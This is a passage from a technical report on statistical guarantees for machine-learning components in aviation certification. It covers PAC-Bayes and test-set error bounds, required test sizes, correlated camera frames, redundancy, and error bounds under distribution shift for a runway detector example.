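PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ supplies the "probably" and ε the "approximately". A *PAC-Bayes* bound does not charge the same price for every setting of the weights. Before looking at the data, the applicant fixes a probability distribution P over the possible weights, the *prior*, which favours some settings over others. After training, the applicant chooses a second distribution Q, the *posterior*, concentrated around the trained weights. The price depends on how far Q has moved from P, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P).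 McAllester's version, in the form that the MLEAP Consortium gives, is

E_out(Q) ≤ E_in(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) ),

where E_in(Q) and E_out(Q) are average errors over networks with weights drawn from Q. It holds for every Q at once, so the applicant may choose Q after seeing the data. The union bound is close to a special case. If P gives M settings equal probability and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln M.

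P is usually a bell curve of width σ around the starting weights w₀, and Q is one of the same width around the trained weights w. The divergence is then ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ². It is small if training did not move the weights far and the network still works with a lot of random noise added to them, which allows a large σ. Each weight that has to be set precisely loosens the bound. With 100,000 images and δ = 5%, a divergence of 5,000 adds 16 percentage points to the error bound, and a divergence of 50 adds 2.1. Even a divergence of zero adds 1.4 points in this version, nearly three times what the runway company can allow. Other versions, such as Seeger's, are tighter when the training error is low.

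The guarantee covers a randomised network that draws fresh weights from Q, but an aircraft would carry one network with fixed weights. An aviation authority used to software that gives the same output for the same input would probably want the guarantee to cover that fixed network.

Compression bounds apply the union bound to networks that developers can describe in b bits, using a code they fixed in advance, because there are at most 2^b such networks. Storing the 1,000 weights in 8 bits each instead of 32 cuts ε from 33 to 17 points. Arora and colleagues, whose 2018 paper EASA cites, found that the layers of a trained network pass real signals on strongly and damp random noise. Developers can therefore replace the weights with a much shorter description while barely changing the outputs, and the bound then depends on the length of that description.

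The result applies to the compressed network rather than the original. In aviation this may be an advantage, since developers often have to shrink a network to fit the aircraft's computer. If they derive the bound for the compressed network and install that version, the bound applies to the network used in flight. EASA already wants applicants to assess how such optimisation affects the network's behaviour.

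### The tightest published values

For a long time these methods did little better than the VC bound on deep networks. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) calls the older guarantees meaningless, giving the example of an error below 200%. It credits PAC-Bayes with producing meaningful guarantees, first for image classification with fairly small networks and large training sets, and more recently for language models.

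Most published successes are on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares bounds on six models, from a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters to a deep convolutional network with 4.2 million. The classical PAC-Bayes bounds, computed from the weights, rise above 100% at about 100,000 parameters. The new bounds depend on the data instead of the number of weights and stay at or below 10.3%. For the deep convolutional networks, the new bounds on the error are 8.8% to 9.4%, with 95% confidence.

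That is a big improvement, but the same networks get only 0.8% to 1.0% of the test images wrong, so the bound is about ten times the error it is meant to limit. The task is also far easier than finding a runway in haze.

Some older certificates are tighter. In 2021 Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified errors below 2% on MNIST by using part of the training data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound. This is valid because the prior does not depend on the images used to compute the bound. But the larger the part used to choose the prior, the more the method resembles training on some images and testing on others, and most of the tightness comes from this resemblance.

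In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Than and Phan certify the trained network itself rather than one with random weights, using a partition of the data fixed beforehand. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) leaves the weights out of the calculation. It replaces the network's final step with a simple rule that finds the stored examples most similar to a new input, judged by the network's internal signals, and copies their answers. The certificate then needs the agreement between the rule and the network, a measure of how stable training is, and the error on held-out data, so it no longer saves the applicant from collecting extra images.

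*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* obtains useful bounds from few examples by combining existing models, which leaves much less to fit to the new data. A company might adapt a general vision model to runways in this way, but it would have to be sure that none of the images used to compute the bound had also been used to train the original model. That is hard to establish for a model someone else trained.

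### Tests on aviation problems

The MLEAP project investigated whether any of these bounds could satisfy EASA. It updated CoDANN I's classification of bounds, selected thirteen and calculated most of them, first on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The consortium designed six networks with about 570,000 to 22 million parameters. It computed the bounds before training, as LM-04 requires, and again afterwards.

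These bounds concern a loss rather than an error rate. The loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so a network that gives equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3. The consortium wanted a gap of at most 0.4. Before training, McAllester's bound ranged from 4 to 28, and Lin and Zhang's reached 62,218. After training, McAllester's fell to between 1.2 and 4.9, and no bound on any of the six networks came close to 0.4. The consortium measured a gap of at most 0.4.

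The consortium then redesigned one of the convolutional networks to have fewer weights, 424,810 in all, and several bounds fell sharply:

| Quantity, after training | Original network | Smaller network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and Zhang's bound | 11 | 6.4 |
| Cantoni's bound (PAC-Bayes) | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| McAllester's bound (PAC-Bayes) | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Arora and colleagues' bound (compression) | 9 | 4.4 |
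| Hardt and colleagues' bound (stability of training) | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Measured gap between training and test loss | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Test accuracy | 91% | 89% |

Adding Cantoni's bound of 0.8 to the training loss of about 0.2 limits the true loss to about 1. The consortium equates this with an average probability of about 37% for the correct class, so the network could still assign a higher probability to a wrong one. The smaller network had better bounds but was two percentage points less accurate.

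The lowest figure, 0.54, is doubtful because the theorem behind it assumes a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), and the loss of a multi-layer network is not convex in its weights. The theorem also bounds the gap on average over training sets, without the confidence level 1 − δ that EASA's definition requires.

The experiment also showed a weakness in LM-14's check against the test set. All these bounds pass because the measured gap is far below them, and a looser bound passes more easily. The consortium concedes that the objective "will be verified" in this case without giving confidence that training and test performance are similar.

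The bounds were also not a good guide to design. Before training, most of them favoured networks with few parameters, and the consortium ranked the smallest fully connected network first based on the table. But when it tuned the fully connected networks on validation data, an eleven-layer network with six times as many parameters looked best.

The project then moved on to three aviation problems: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and ACAS Xu collision avoidance. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. This is encouraging for functions with a few numerical inputs, but the bounds will normally be inconclusive for a camera-based detector.

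The consortium recommends relying on "a bundle of clues" about generalisation. It would add statistical comparisons between models, simulated operating conditions, analysis of individual errors, and *conformal prediction*, which gives each output a range meant to contain the true value with a chosen frequency. These are reasonable steps for an applicant, but most of them do not yield an ε.

*Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (Vidot, 2022) applies PAC-Bayes to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to fool the model. Most research on these inputs looks for the worst possible alteration, but Vidot bounds the average error over random alterations. The bound applies to a model that takes a weighted majority vote among many simpler ones. Vidot considers the method compatible with EASA's first guidance on machine learning.

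The thesis shows that the approach can be adapted to disturbed inputs, but its experiments use small tasks, such as telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. The averaging is better suited to sensor noise than to deliberate attacks, because a rare but disastrous alteration hardly affects an average. The applicant also has to specify how often each alteration occurs, so the reliability of a bound for camera noise depends on how accurately the noise is modelled.

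### The same-distribution assumption

Every bound in this section assumes that the data are independent and come from the same distribution, including the data the network receives once the aircraft enters service. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed". Both assumptions are doubtful for flight data.

The images are not independent, because they come in sequences. Suppose the company's 100,000 images come from 200 approaches of 500 images each. Successive frames are almost identical, so if the detector misses the runway in one, it will probably miss it in the next. In the worst case the company has only 200 independent observations, and Hoeffding's ε for a fixed network rises from 0.43 to 9.6 percentage points. Filming the same approaches at a higher frame rate would not lower it.

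The MLEAP Consortium ran into both problems when it enlarged the Fashion-MNIST training set with slightly rotated and shifted copies. The test loss fell until the set reached 100,000 images, then rose as the set grew towards a million. The consortium thinks this happened because the altered copies outnumbered the originals, so the training set no longer represented the test set. Setting N to a million in one of the formulas above would have given a smaller ε than setting it to 100,000, even though the network was worse.

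The other half of the assumption, that data in service follow the same distribution as the training data, matters more in operation. EASA describes E_out as the "expected operational error", but the formulas bound the expected error under the distribution that produced the training data. The two are equal only if operation follows that distribution too. Durand and colleagues build this condition into their framework by requiring that the training, validation and test sets all represent the ODD identically. The MLEAP Consortium calls identical distribution a strong assumption and acknowledges that in many real situations it does not hold in service.

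The runway detector's error differed by nearly three points between an average year and a hazy winter. None of the formulas accounts for this difference, because the number of images, the size of the network and the distance that training moved the weights are the same in both seasons. A tighter PAC-Bayes certificate would therefore be no more valid in winter than a loose one that fell below the true gap.

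## Bounds computed from an independent test set

An applicant can compute a bound that does not depend on the size of the network by holding some data out of training. The trained network is chosen without using those data, so the bound needs no penalty for the other settings the training algorithm could have chosen. A network with five million weights gets the same bound as one with a thousand if both make the same number of errors on the same number of test images.

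Test-based bounds can be much tighter than complexity-based ones. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the camera-based landing system that Daedalean studied with the FAA. It cites a complexity-based bound that guaranteed only 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network that scored 65%. A score of 65% on 50,000 unused test images would guarantee about 64.6% accuracy with 95% confidence. However, a test-based bound doesn't explain why a network generalises. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend using test data to calculate the guaranteed accuracy, and complexity-based methods to look for networks that are too complex for their data.

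### The exact bound

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, which makes it wasteful when errors are rare. The *Clopper–Pearson* bound, named after two statisticians, uses the binomial distribution directly. If a system fails k times in n independent tests, the upper limit p on its failure probability is the solution of

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. If the true failure probability were higher than this limit, a result as good as the one observed would occur less than δ of the time. Suppose a runway detector gets 170 of 10,000 independent test images wrong, or 1.7%. With δ = 5%, the exact limit is 1.9%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.9%.

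With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p is close to ln(1/δ) / n. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so a bound of p requires about 3/p tests without a failure.

For the runway detector, a test could be a whole approach, and a failure could mean losing the runway for more than five seconds. If the company flies 30,000 independent approaches without a failure, it can claim a failure rate of at most about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Durand and colleagues allow this rate for "runway not detected" in their illustrative analysis. Hoeffding's inequality would require 150 million approaches for the same claim. The table gives the number of tests needed for 95% confidence and how long the failure-free series would take at 100 approaches a day.

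| Failure probability to show | Tests, no failures | Tests, one failure | Time at 100 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10⁴ | 30,000 | 47,400 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10⁵ | 300,000 | 474,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10⁷ | 30 million | 47.4 million | 820 years |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 82,000 years |

The same counts apply to hours. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10⁵ per flight hour, the FAA's limit for a major failure condition, a company needs 300,000 hours without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the hours needed by only about half.

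### Frames from the same flight

Frames from the same approach are not independent of each other, whether they are in the training set or the test set. Twenty-five two-minute approaches filmed at ten images a second yield 30,000 frames, but in the worst case these count as 25 observations. Success on all 25 would only support a failure rate below about 11%.

The effective number of independent frames usually lies between these extremes. If each approach supplies m frames and the errors on any two of its frames have a correlation of ρ, n frames are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,200 frames per approach, even a correlation of 0.05 makes 30,000 frames equivalent to only about 490 independent ones.

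Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images at six frames a second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. Filming at 30 frames a second would cut the flying to nine hours, but the images would be less diverse.

An illustrative calculation bounds a network's average error on each of six quantities describing the runway's position in the image. It assumes a million independent test images with the same results as the validation images, which gives a margin of about 0.03, in units of the uncertainty that the network itself predicts. But a million images covering 46 hours represent only about 1,400 two-minute approaches, and if each approach counted as a single observation, the margin would be 0.77. The calculation also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, but the observed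 departures from that curve were mostly among the largest errors, which matter most for safety.

The usual remedy is to count only independent units as observations. For a claim about approaches to known airports, the unit may be one approach. For a claim that the detector works at airports absent from its training data, the unit is the airport, so 300 approaches at each of 100 new airports give only 100 observations of its performance at a new airport.

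### Reused test sets and wrong labels

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is the report on EASA's second project with Daedalean. It accepts that developers may evaluate several models on one test set, but only under careful control.

By the union bound, a company that wants to test ten finished networks and install whichever passes must use δ/10 for each, which raises the required number of failure-free approaches from 30,000 to 53,000. The same number is enough for ten successive attempts if a separate team holds the test set and replies only "pass" or "fail", because the tenth network then depends on the test data only through nine "fail" replies. The δ/10 correction is no longer enough if the developers see the images on which the network failed.

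Changing the plan midway also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the company intends to fly 30,000 approaches, sees one failure, and carries on to 47,400 without another. If this is allowed, a system whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass, at either 30,000 or 47,400 approaches, about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Dropping data on which the system performs badly is worse. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their illustration because the network's errors there had a clear bias, probably for lack of training data. In a certification test, a company could do this only if the ODD had excluded such runways before the test began.

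Labels are a separate problem, because a person who marks runway corners in a hazy photograph may put them in the wrong place. If the network is right and the label is wrong, the test counts a false failure, which is costly but safe. The dangerous case is a network that repeats the annotator's mistake, perhaps because the same annotators labelled its training data. The true error rate can then exceed the measured one, but only by as much as the labels' own error rate:

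P(network wrong) ≤ P(network disagrees with label) + P(label wrong).

To claim an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the company therefore has to bound both the rate at which the network disagrees with the labels and the rate at which the labels are wrong. If it allots 1 in 20,000 to each and wants 95% confidence overall, it needs about 74,000 tests without a disagreement and 74,000 checked labels without a mistake. The labels have to be checked against a better source than the same photograph, such as a surveyed runway position combined with precise satellite positioning of the aircraft.

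### From errors per image to failures per hour

If a network errs with probability p on each camera image and processes K images an hour, the probability of at least one error in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to Ktp when that product is small. At ten images a second, K is 36,000, and a detector with a 1.7% error rate would make about 600 errors an hour.

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, uses this arithmetic to compare image classifiers with safety standards. If every error counts as a failure, even the limit for a minor failure condition, 1 in 1,000 hours, requires an accuracy of about 0.99999997, or one error in 36 million images. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 were wrong on more than 1% of images even when allowed five answers per image. They could have met the limit only by processing at most one image every ten hours. Lohn therefore argues that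 AI faces a reliability problem before it faces a testing problem. These figures do not include the effect of data shift, which Lohn also studied.

Showing that a network errs on at most one in 36 million images takes 108 million independent images without an error, which is 3,000 hours of flight. A faster camera would not reduce the flight time, because the required accuracy per image rises with the frame rate.

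### Combining several frames

Most airborne systems do not act on a single image, so not every error counts. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works backwards from the safety assessment to the network. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system has time to examine 12 images, and it confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so a failure takes seven misses. If misses are independent and each has probability p, the system fails with probability

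Σ (i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ.

This meets the limit when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which lowers the failure probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is then good enough, although by Lohn's arithmetic it would have to be nearly perfect. The result depends on the choice of threshold. An earlier analysis of the same system required the network to detect the sign in at least five of 12 images and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, which in Pai's model gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

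Pai then derives a test size from a tolerance ε of 0.012, which is half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and a δ of 10⁻³, chosen in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety target. With these values, Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,393 independent images. Pai acknowledges that this is pessimistic, and the exact binomial bound would need roughly a quarter as many. The rule gives applicants a concrete way to choose δ, for which EASA gives no value, but it rests on comparing the orders of magnitude of two different things, since the target applies to one taxi operation and δ to the whole test.

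The independence assumption is weak because images of the same sign are as closely related as frames from one approach. Suppose the network misses 10% of all images because it never recognises one sign in ten, perhaps because those signs are faded. It meets the per-image requirement, but the system fails at one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as often as the formula predicts. Even if glare hid only one sign in a thousand in all 12 images, the system would fail about five times as often as its limit allows.

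Pai concedes that the images are correlated but argues that the model is still suitable for setting requirements, because random failure lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. This argument doesn't show that the requirements are strict enough, since the faded-sign network satisfies the per-image requirement. Pai insists that engineers verify the finished system on real image sequences, without the independence assumption. A direct check of the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit would take about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign. The derived requirement helps a team design the network but does not replace the system test. Pai also notes that the current requirements are too optimistic because the analysis leaves out false alarms.

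### Redundancy and fallbacks

Engineers often build reliable systems from less reliable parts by duplicating them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run a second, the system fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, that probability could be anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

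Experiments have found that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In one described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than independent versions would have.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this can happen even when separate teams write the versions. Some inputs are harder than others, and a failure by one version suggests a hard input, on which the other versions are also more likely to fail. The invented runway detector from the first section fails on 1% of clear images and on 8% of images taken in haze or at dusk, which make up a tenth of the total. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates, and the two fail independently within each condition.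 Multiplying the overall failure rates, 1.7% by 1.7%, gives a joint failure rate of 0.029%. The correct rate is 0.073%, about two and a half times as high, because most of the joint failures occur in haze or at dusk.

The failures of two networks trained on the same images will probably be more dependent than this, because their training data have the same gaps. Balduzzi and colleagues combine several networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and say that a complete assessment would have to study and justify the differences in how the networks fail.

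The severity of an error depends on the available fallback. In their hazard analysis, the same authors class the loss of landing guidance as a minor failure when a pilot can land visually in daylight. Wrong guidance without a warning is major. If the aircraft lands itself, undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic, and they call for an independent monitor that checks the guidance against other sensors.

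If the network's guidance is wrong on one approach in 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of these cases, undetected errors occur once in 100,000 approaches. To show the 99% figure by testing, however, the company needs about 300 independent cases of wrong guidance, all of them caught, and collecting these takes about 300,000 approaches. Testing the whole system directly would take about as many. The company saves flights only if it can produce realistic errors on purpose, for example in simulation, or can justify on physical grounds that the monitor and the network fail independently, as when the monitor uses radio signals and the network uses a camera.

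### The case against very low rates

The long test times in the table are an old problem. Butler and Finelli calculated what it would take to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight by running the software until it fails. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years. They conclude that statistical testing cannot quantify reliability at this level. Replicated programs do not help, because the rate of joint failures is also too low to measure. A year or a century of testing without a joint failure may suggest that the programs fail independently, but the system could still be a thousand times worse than calculated.

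Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts with no information and sees software run for t hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without one. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the software an even chance of running for another billion.

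Other evidence adds only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its past projects, an observer with no prior opinion of it should still put the chance of failure on the eleventh at about 8%. Repairing faults does not solve the problem either, because a repair may introduce a new fault, and only further long testing can rule this out. This is an even greater concern for a retrained network, since retraining can change every weight.

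Littlewood and Strigini still see a purpose in the targets, noting that even a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They object to claims that nobody can demonstrate, which Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to give up. Aviation already avoids such claims for conventional software, but a network with a known error rate can't rely on an assurance level alone. The objection therefore limits where authorities can allow networks without independent protection.

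### Replies to the objection

One reply is that many useful failure-rate targets are not ultra-low. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to demand quantification, and a company that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Practice differs between industries. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to show that way. For the runway detector, testing on 30,000 approaches would be expensive but possible, at least if the approaches are independent.

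Faster testing also helps some systems. Butler and Finelli concede that a program which receives one input a day, and which engineers can test in a tenth of a second, could reach the 10⁻⁹ level in 1.3 years. They consider this irrelevant to flight control, where inputs arrive ten or more times a second. Faster testing could help a collision-avoidance network, because a simulator can generate encounters much faster than aircraft meet them. The bound would then cover only the simulated encounters, and the company would have to show separately that these resemble real ones. Faster computing would rarely help camera networks much, because collecting and labelling real images takes most of the time.

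Evidence also accumulates after approval. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft making five approaches a day each would reach 300,000 approaches in two months and 30 million in about 16 years. Such service records can confirm a low rate, but they come too late for the first approval, and even this fleet would need about 1,600 years to reach three billion approaches.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* for a formal treatment of confidence, because experts can rarely be certain that a reliability claim is true. Their argument bears on how to combine ε and δ, which EASA leaves open. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a detector fails on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. In the worst case, the detector fails on every approach if the claim is false, which makes the probability of failure on the next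 approach just over 5%. To bring that probability down to 1 in 10,000, the assessor could set both δ and the claimed failure rate to 1 in 20,000. This takes about 200,000 failure-free approaches, instead of the 30,000 needed for the original claim.

The worst case is too pessimistic, since a detector that always failed could not have completed 30,000 approaches. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no information, would put the chance of failure on the next approach at about 1 in 30,000 after the same test. A safety analyst can use this single probability directly, but it depends on the prior belief, which the authority would have to agree to before the test.

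## Bounds that hold when flight data differ

If the runway company's detector has no failures in 30,000 independent test approaches, the zero-failure rule lets the company claim with 95% confidence that the detector fails on at most 1 approach in 10,000. The claim holds only for flights that follow the same distribution as the test flights, and the airline's flights will follow a different one. To extend the claim to the airline's flights, the company has to assume something about how the two distributions differ, then measure or argue for the quantity in that assumption. Depending on the assumption, the methods below give bounds from 3 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 10 for the same shift.

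### Why some assumption is necessary

In the earlier example of two parallel runways, suppose the aircraft is about to land on the left runway in 95% of the company's images. A network that always picks the left runway then has an error of 5%. If the airline lands on the right runway 80% of the time, the network's error in service is 80%, even though the images can be the same in both cases. A statistician who had every test image with its correct answer, and every image from the airline's cameras without answers, could not tell whether the error in service was 5% or 80%.

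Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even perfect knowledge of the development distribution and of the inputs in service determines the error in service only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between service inputs and correct answers. No method of estimating the error therefore works for every kind of shift. In their example, the same inputs could result from covariate shift or from *label shift*, in which the classes change in frequency but examples of each class look the same as before. The two explanations imply different errors, so no method can estimate the error correctly under both.

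Covariate shift requires the correct answer for each image to stay the same, which rules out the runway example. On its own, it still guarantees nothing about a model's performance in service. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with evenly spaced points on a line. The development data contain only odd-numbered points, whose correct answer is always "no", and service brings only even-numbered points, whose correct answer is always "yes". Covariate shift holds because no point changes its answer, yet a model that learned to answer "no" everywhere is always right in development and always wrong in service. Camera images usually present the same problem. The same image almost never occurs twice, so covariate shift is consistent with any correct answers for the images seen in service.

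If the test data cover only some of the conditions met in service, an error bound can still hold, but it is weaker. For example, if 1% of the airline's approaches end at snow-covered runways and the company never tested on snow, the detector may fail on all of them, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the corresponding theorem for learning, that a method using only development data cannot guarantee a low error when two possible service tasks differ only on inputs those data lack.

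### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If P is the development distribution and Q the distribution in service,

d(P, Q) = max over events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

"The detector fails" is one such event, so its probability can't differ by more than d:

E_service ≤ E_development + d(P, Q).

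With a development bound of 1 in 10,000 and a distance of 0.01, the bound in service is 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. The bound holds for any network and any shift, as long as the distance covers the images together with their correct answers. If the company measures the distance on the images alone, it must also assume covariate shift. Some texts, including *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), define the distance as twice the value used here, while *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) uses the ordinary definition. An applicant who takes the distance from one text and the formula from another can get the distance term wrong by a factor of two.

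The bound is loose for rare failures because it covers the case where the whole shift falls on inputs where the detector fails. To keep the bound below 2 in 10,000, the company would need a distance of at most 1 in 10,000. In the hazy winter in the earlier example, the share of haze and dusk rises from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 0.4. The bound is then 41.7%, while the true error is 4.5%.

Redko and colleagues also note that nobody can estimate the distance from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. Two collections of camera images will practically never share an image, so the samples look much the same whether the distributions are identical or do not overlap at all. The company can compute the distance from the known frequencies of a few conditions, such as weather categories, but only if it assumes that nothing else changes.

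### A limit on the density ratio

Rare failures need a bound that multiplies the error instead of adding to it. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x in development, q(x) its frequency in service, and e(x) the probability that the network gets x wrong. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same in both, so

E_service = Σ q(x)·e(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)]·p(x)·e(x) ≤ Λ·E_development,

where Λ is the largest value of the *density ratio* q(x)/p(x). If no input is more than five times as common in service as in development, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 5 in 10,000. The same limit of 5 would allow a total variation distance of up to 0.8, which would make the additive bound useless. In the hazy winter the largest ratio is also 5, and the bound is 8.5%, about twice the true error.

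Λ has to hold for every input, so one airport missing from the test flights makes it infinite. The company also cannot work out density ratios for individual images, so in practice it has to group approaches into conditions and assume that the approaches within each condition are distributed in service as they were in the tests.

Suppose 100 of the 30,000 test approaches were in fog, and 10% of approaches in service will be. Fog is then 30 times as common in service as in the tests, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000.

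The company can lower Λ by choosing which approaches to fly. If it had flown 3,000 of its 30,000 approaches in fog, Λ would be 1 and the original bound would hold. The company can also plan for an uncertain share of fog in service. If that share could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, clear approaches make up between 70% and 95%. The test mix that minimises Λ has fog and clear approaches in proportion to their maximum shares, 30 to 95, which means 24% fog. Λ is then the sum of the maximum shares, or 1.25. With 37,500 failure-free approaches in that mix instead of 30,000, the company can claim 1 in 10,000 for every share of fog in the range.

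Covering every possible mix of conditions requires far more data, since Λ then equals the number of conditions and each condition needs its own 30,000 approaches. The earlier ODD, with 59,049 combinations, would need about 1.8 billion approaches.

A guarantee given before service also has to allow for the worst mix of conditions, even if that mix never occurs. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026), which deals with financial markets, derives a minimum for this allowance, which is the difference between a condition's worst future share and its past share, multiplied by the difference in error between the conditions. For the hazy winter, that is 0.4 times 7 points, so a valid certificate has to exceed the development error by at least 2.8 points, even if the winter turns out clear.

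### Reweighting by condition

The company can also bound each condition separately and combine the results. It splits its 5% chance of being wrong into 2.5% for fog and 2.5% for clear approaches, so that both bounds hold together with 95% confidence. At 97.5% confidence, 100 approaches without a failure limit the failure rate in fog to 3.6%, and 29,900 limit the rate in clear conditions to 1.2 in 10,000. With 10% fog in service,

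0.1 × 0.036 + 0.9 × 0.00012 ≈ 0.0037,

or about 4 in 1,000. This is slightly worse than the 3 in 1,000 from the density ratio, because splitting the confidence has a cost. In return, the company gets a separate figure for fog. A safety analyst would need that figure if the FAA applied its usual rule and set the probability of fog to 1. The bound would then be 3.6%, and only more flights in fog could lower it. Those 100 approaches account for almost the whole of the combined bound, so adding 10,000 clear approaches would hardly change it.

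*Importance weighting* is the general form of this calculation. Each test example gets a weight wᵢ equal to its density ratio, and the estimated error in service is the weighted average

(1/n)·Σ wᵢ·errorᵢ,

where errorᵢ is 1 if the network got example i wrong and 0 otherwise. In the hazy winter, the weights are 0.56 for clear images and 5 for those in haze or at dusk, and they turn the plain average of 1.7% into the true error of 4.5%.

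The estimate depends heavily on the few examples with large weights. Statisticians often describe the loss of precision by an *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates to the distance between the two distributions: it is roughly the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. In the fog example the average squared weight is 3.8 and n_eff is about 7,900. If the company put 7,900 into the zero-failure rule, it would claim about 4 in 10,000, which is almost eight times too optimistic. The effective sample size is meant for quantities that vary about equally everywhere, and failures may occur only in fog, where the company has 100 approaches. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticise the formula more generally. They find that it rests on so many assumptions and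 approximations that it is hard to call it even a reasonable approximation.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, point out simple cases in which weighting fails, and prove guarantees for weights with a known maximum and for unbounded weights whose average square is finite. But knowing only the average square gives a much weaker bound for rare failures. Redko and colleagues list a bound of this type which, in its simplest case, limits the error in service to the square root of the product of the development error and the average squared weight. For the fog example that is √(0.0001 × 3.8), or 2.0%, compared with 0.3% from the bound that uses the maximum weight.

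Estimating weights for whole images, without naming conditions, would avoid the grouping assumption, but it seems out of reach. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the number of examples needed to learn a new task can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very favourable assumptions. In one theorem, every input is at least half as common in development as in service, and the correct answer in service is either always "yes" or always "no". A learner still needs roughly as many examples as the square root of the number of possible inputs. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, that square root has about 180,000 digits. Redko and colleagues conclude that useful estimates of the ratio between development and service frequencies need prohibitively large samples.

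Weighting can also make a network worse when developers use it for retraining. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that look identical in the training data. Reweighting the data to match the service inputs greatly improves the result in one task but makes it much worse in the other.

### Divergence and joint error

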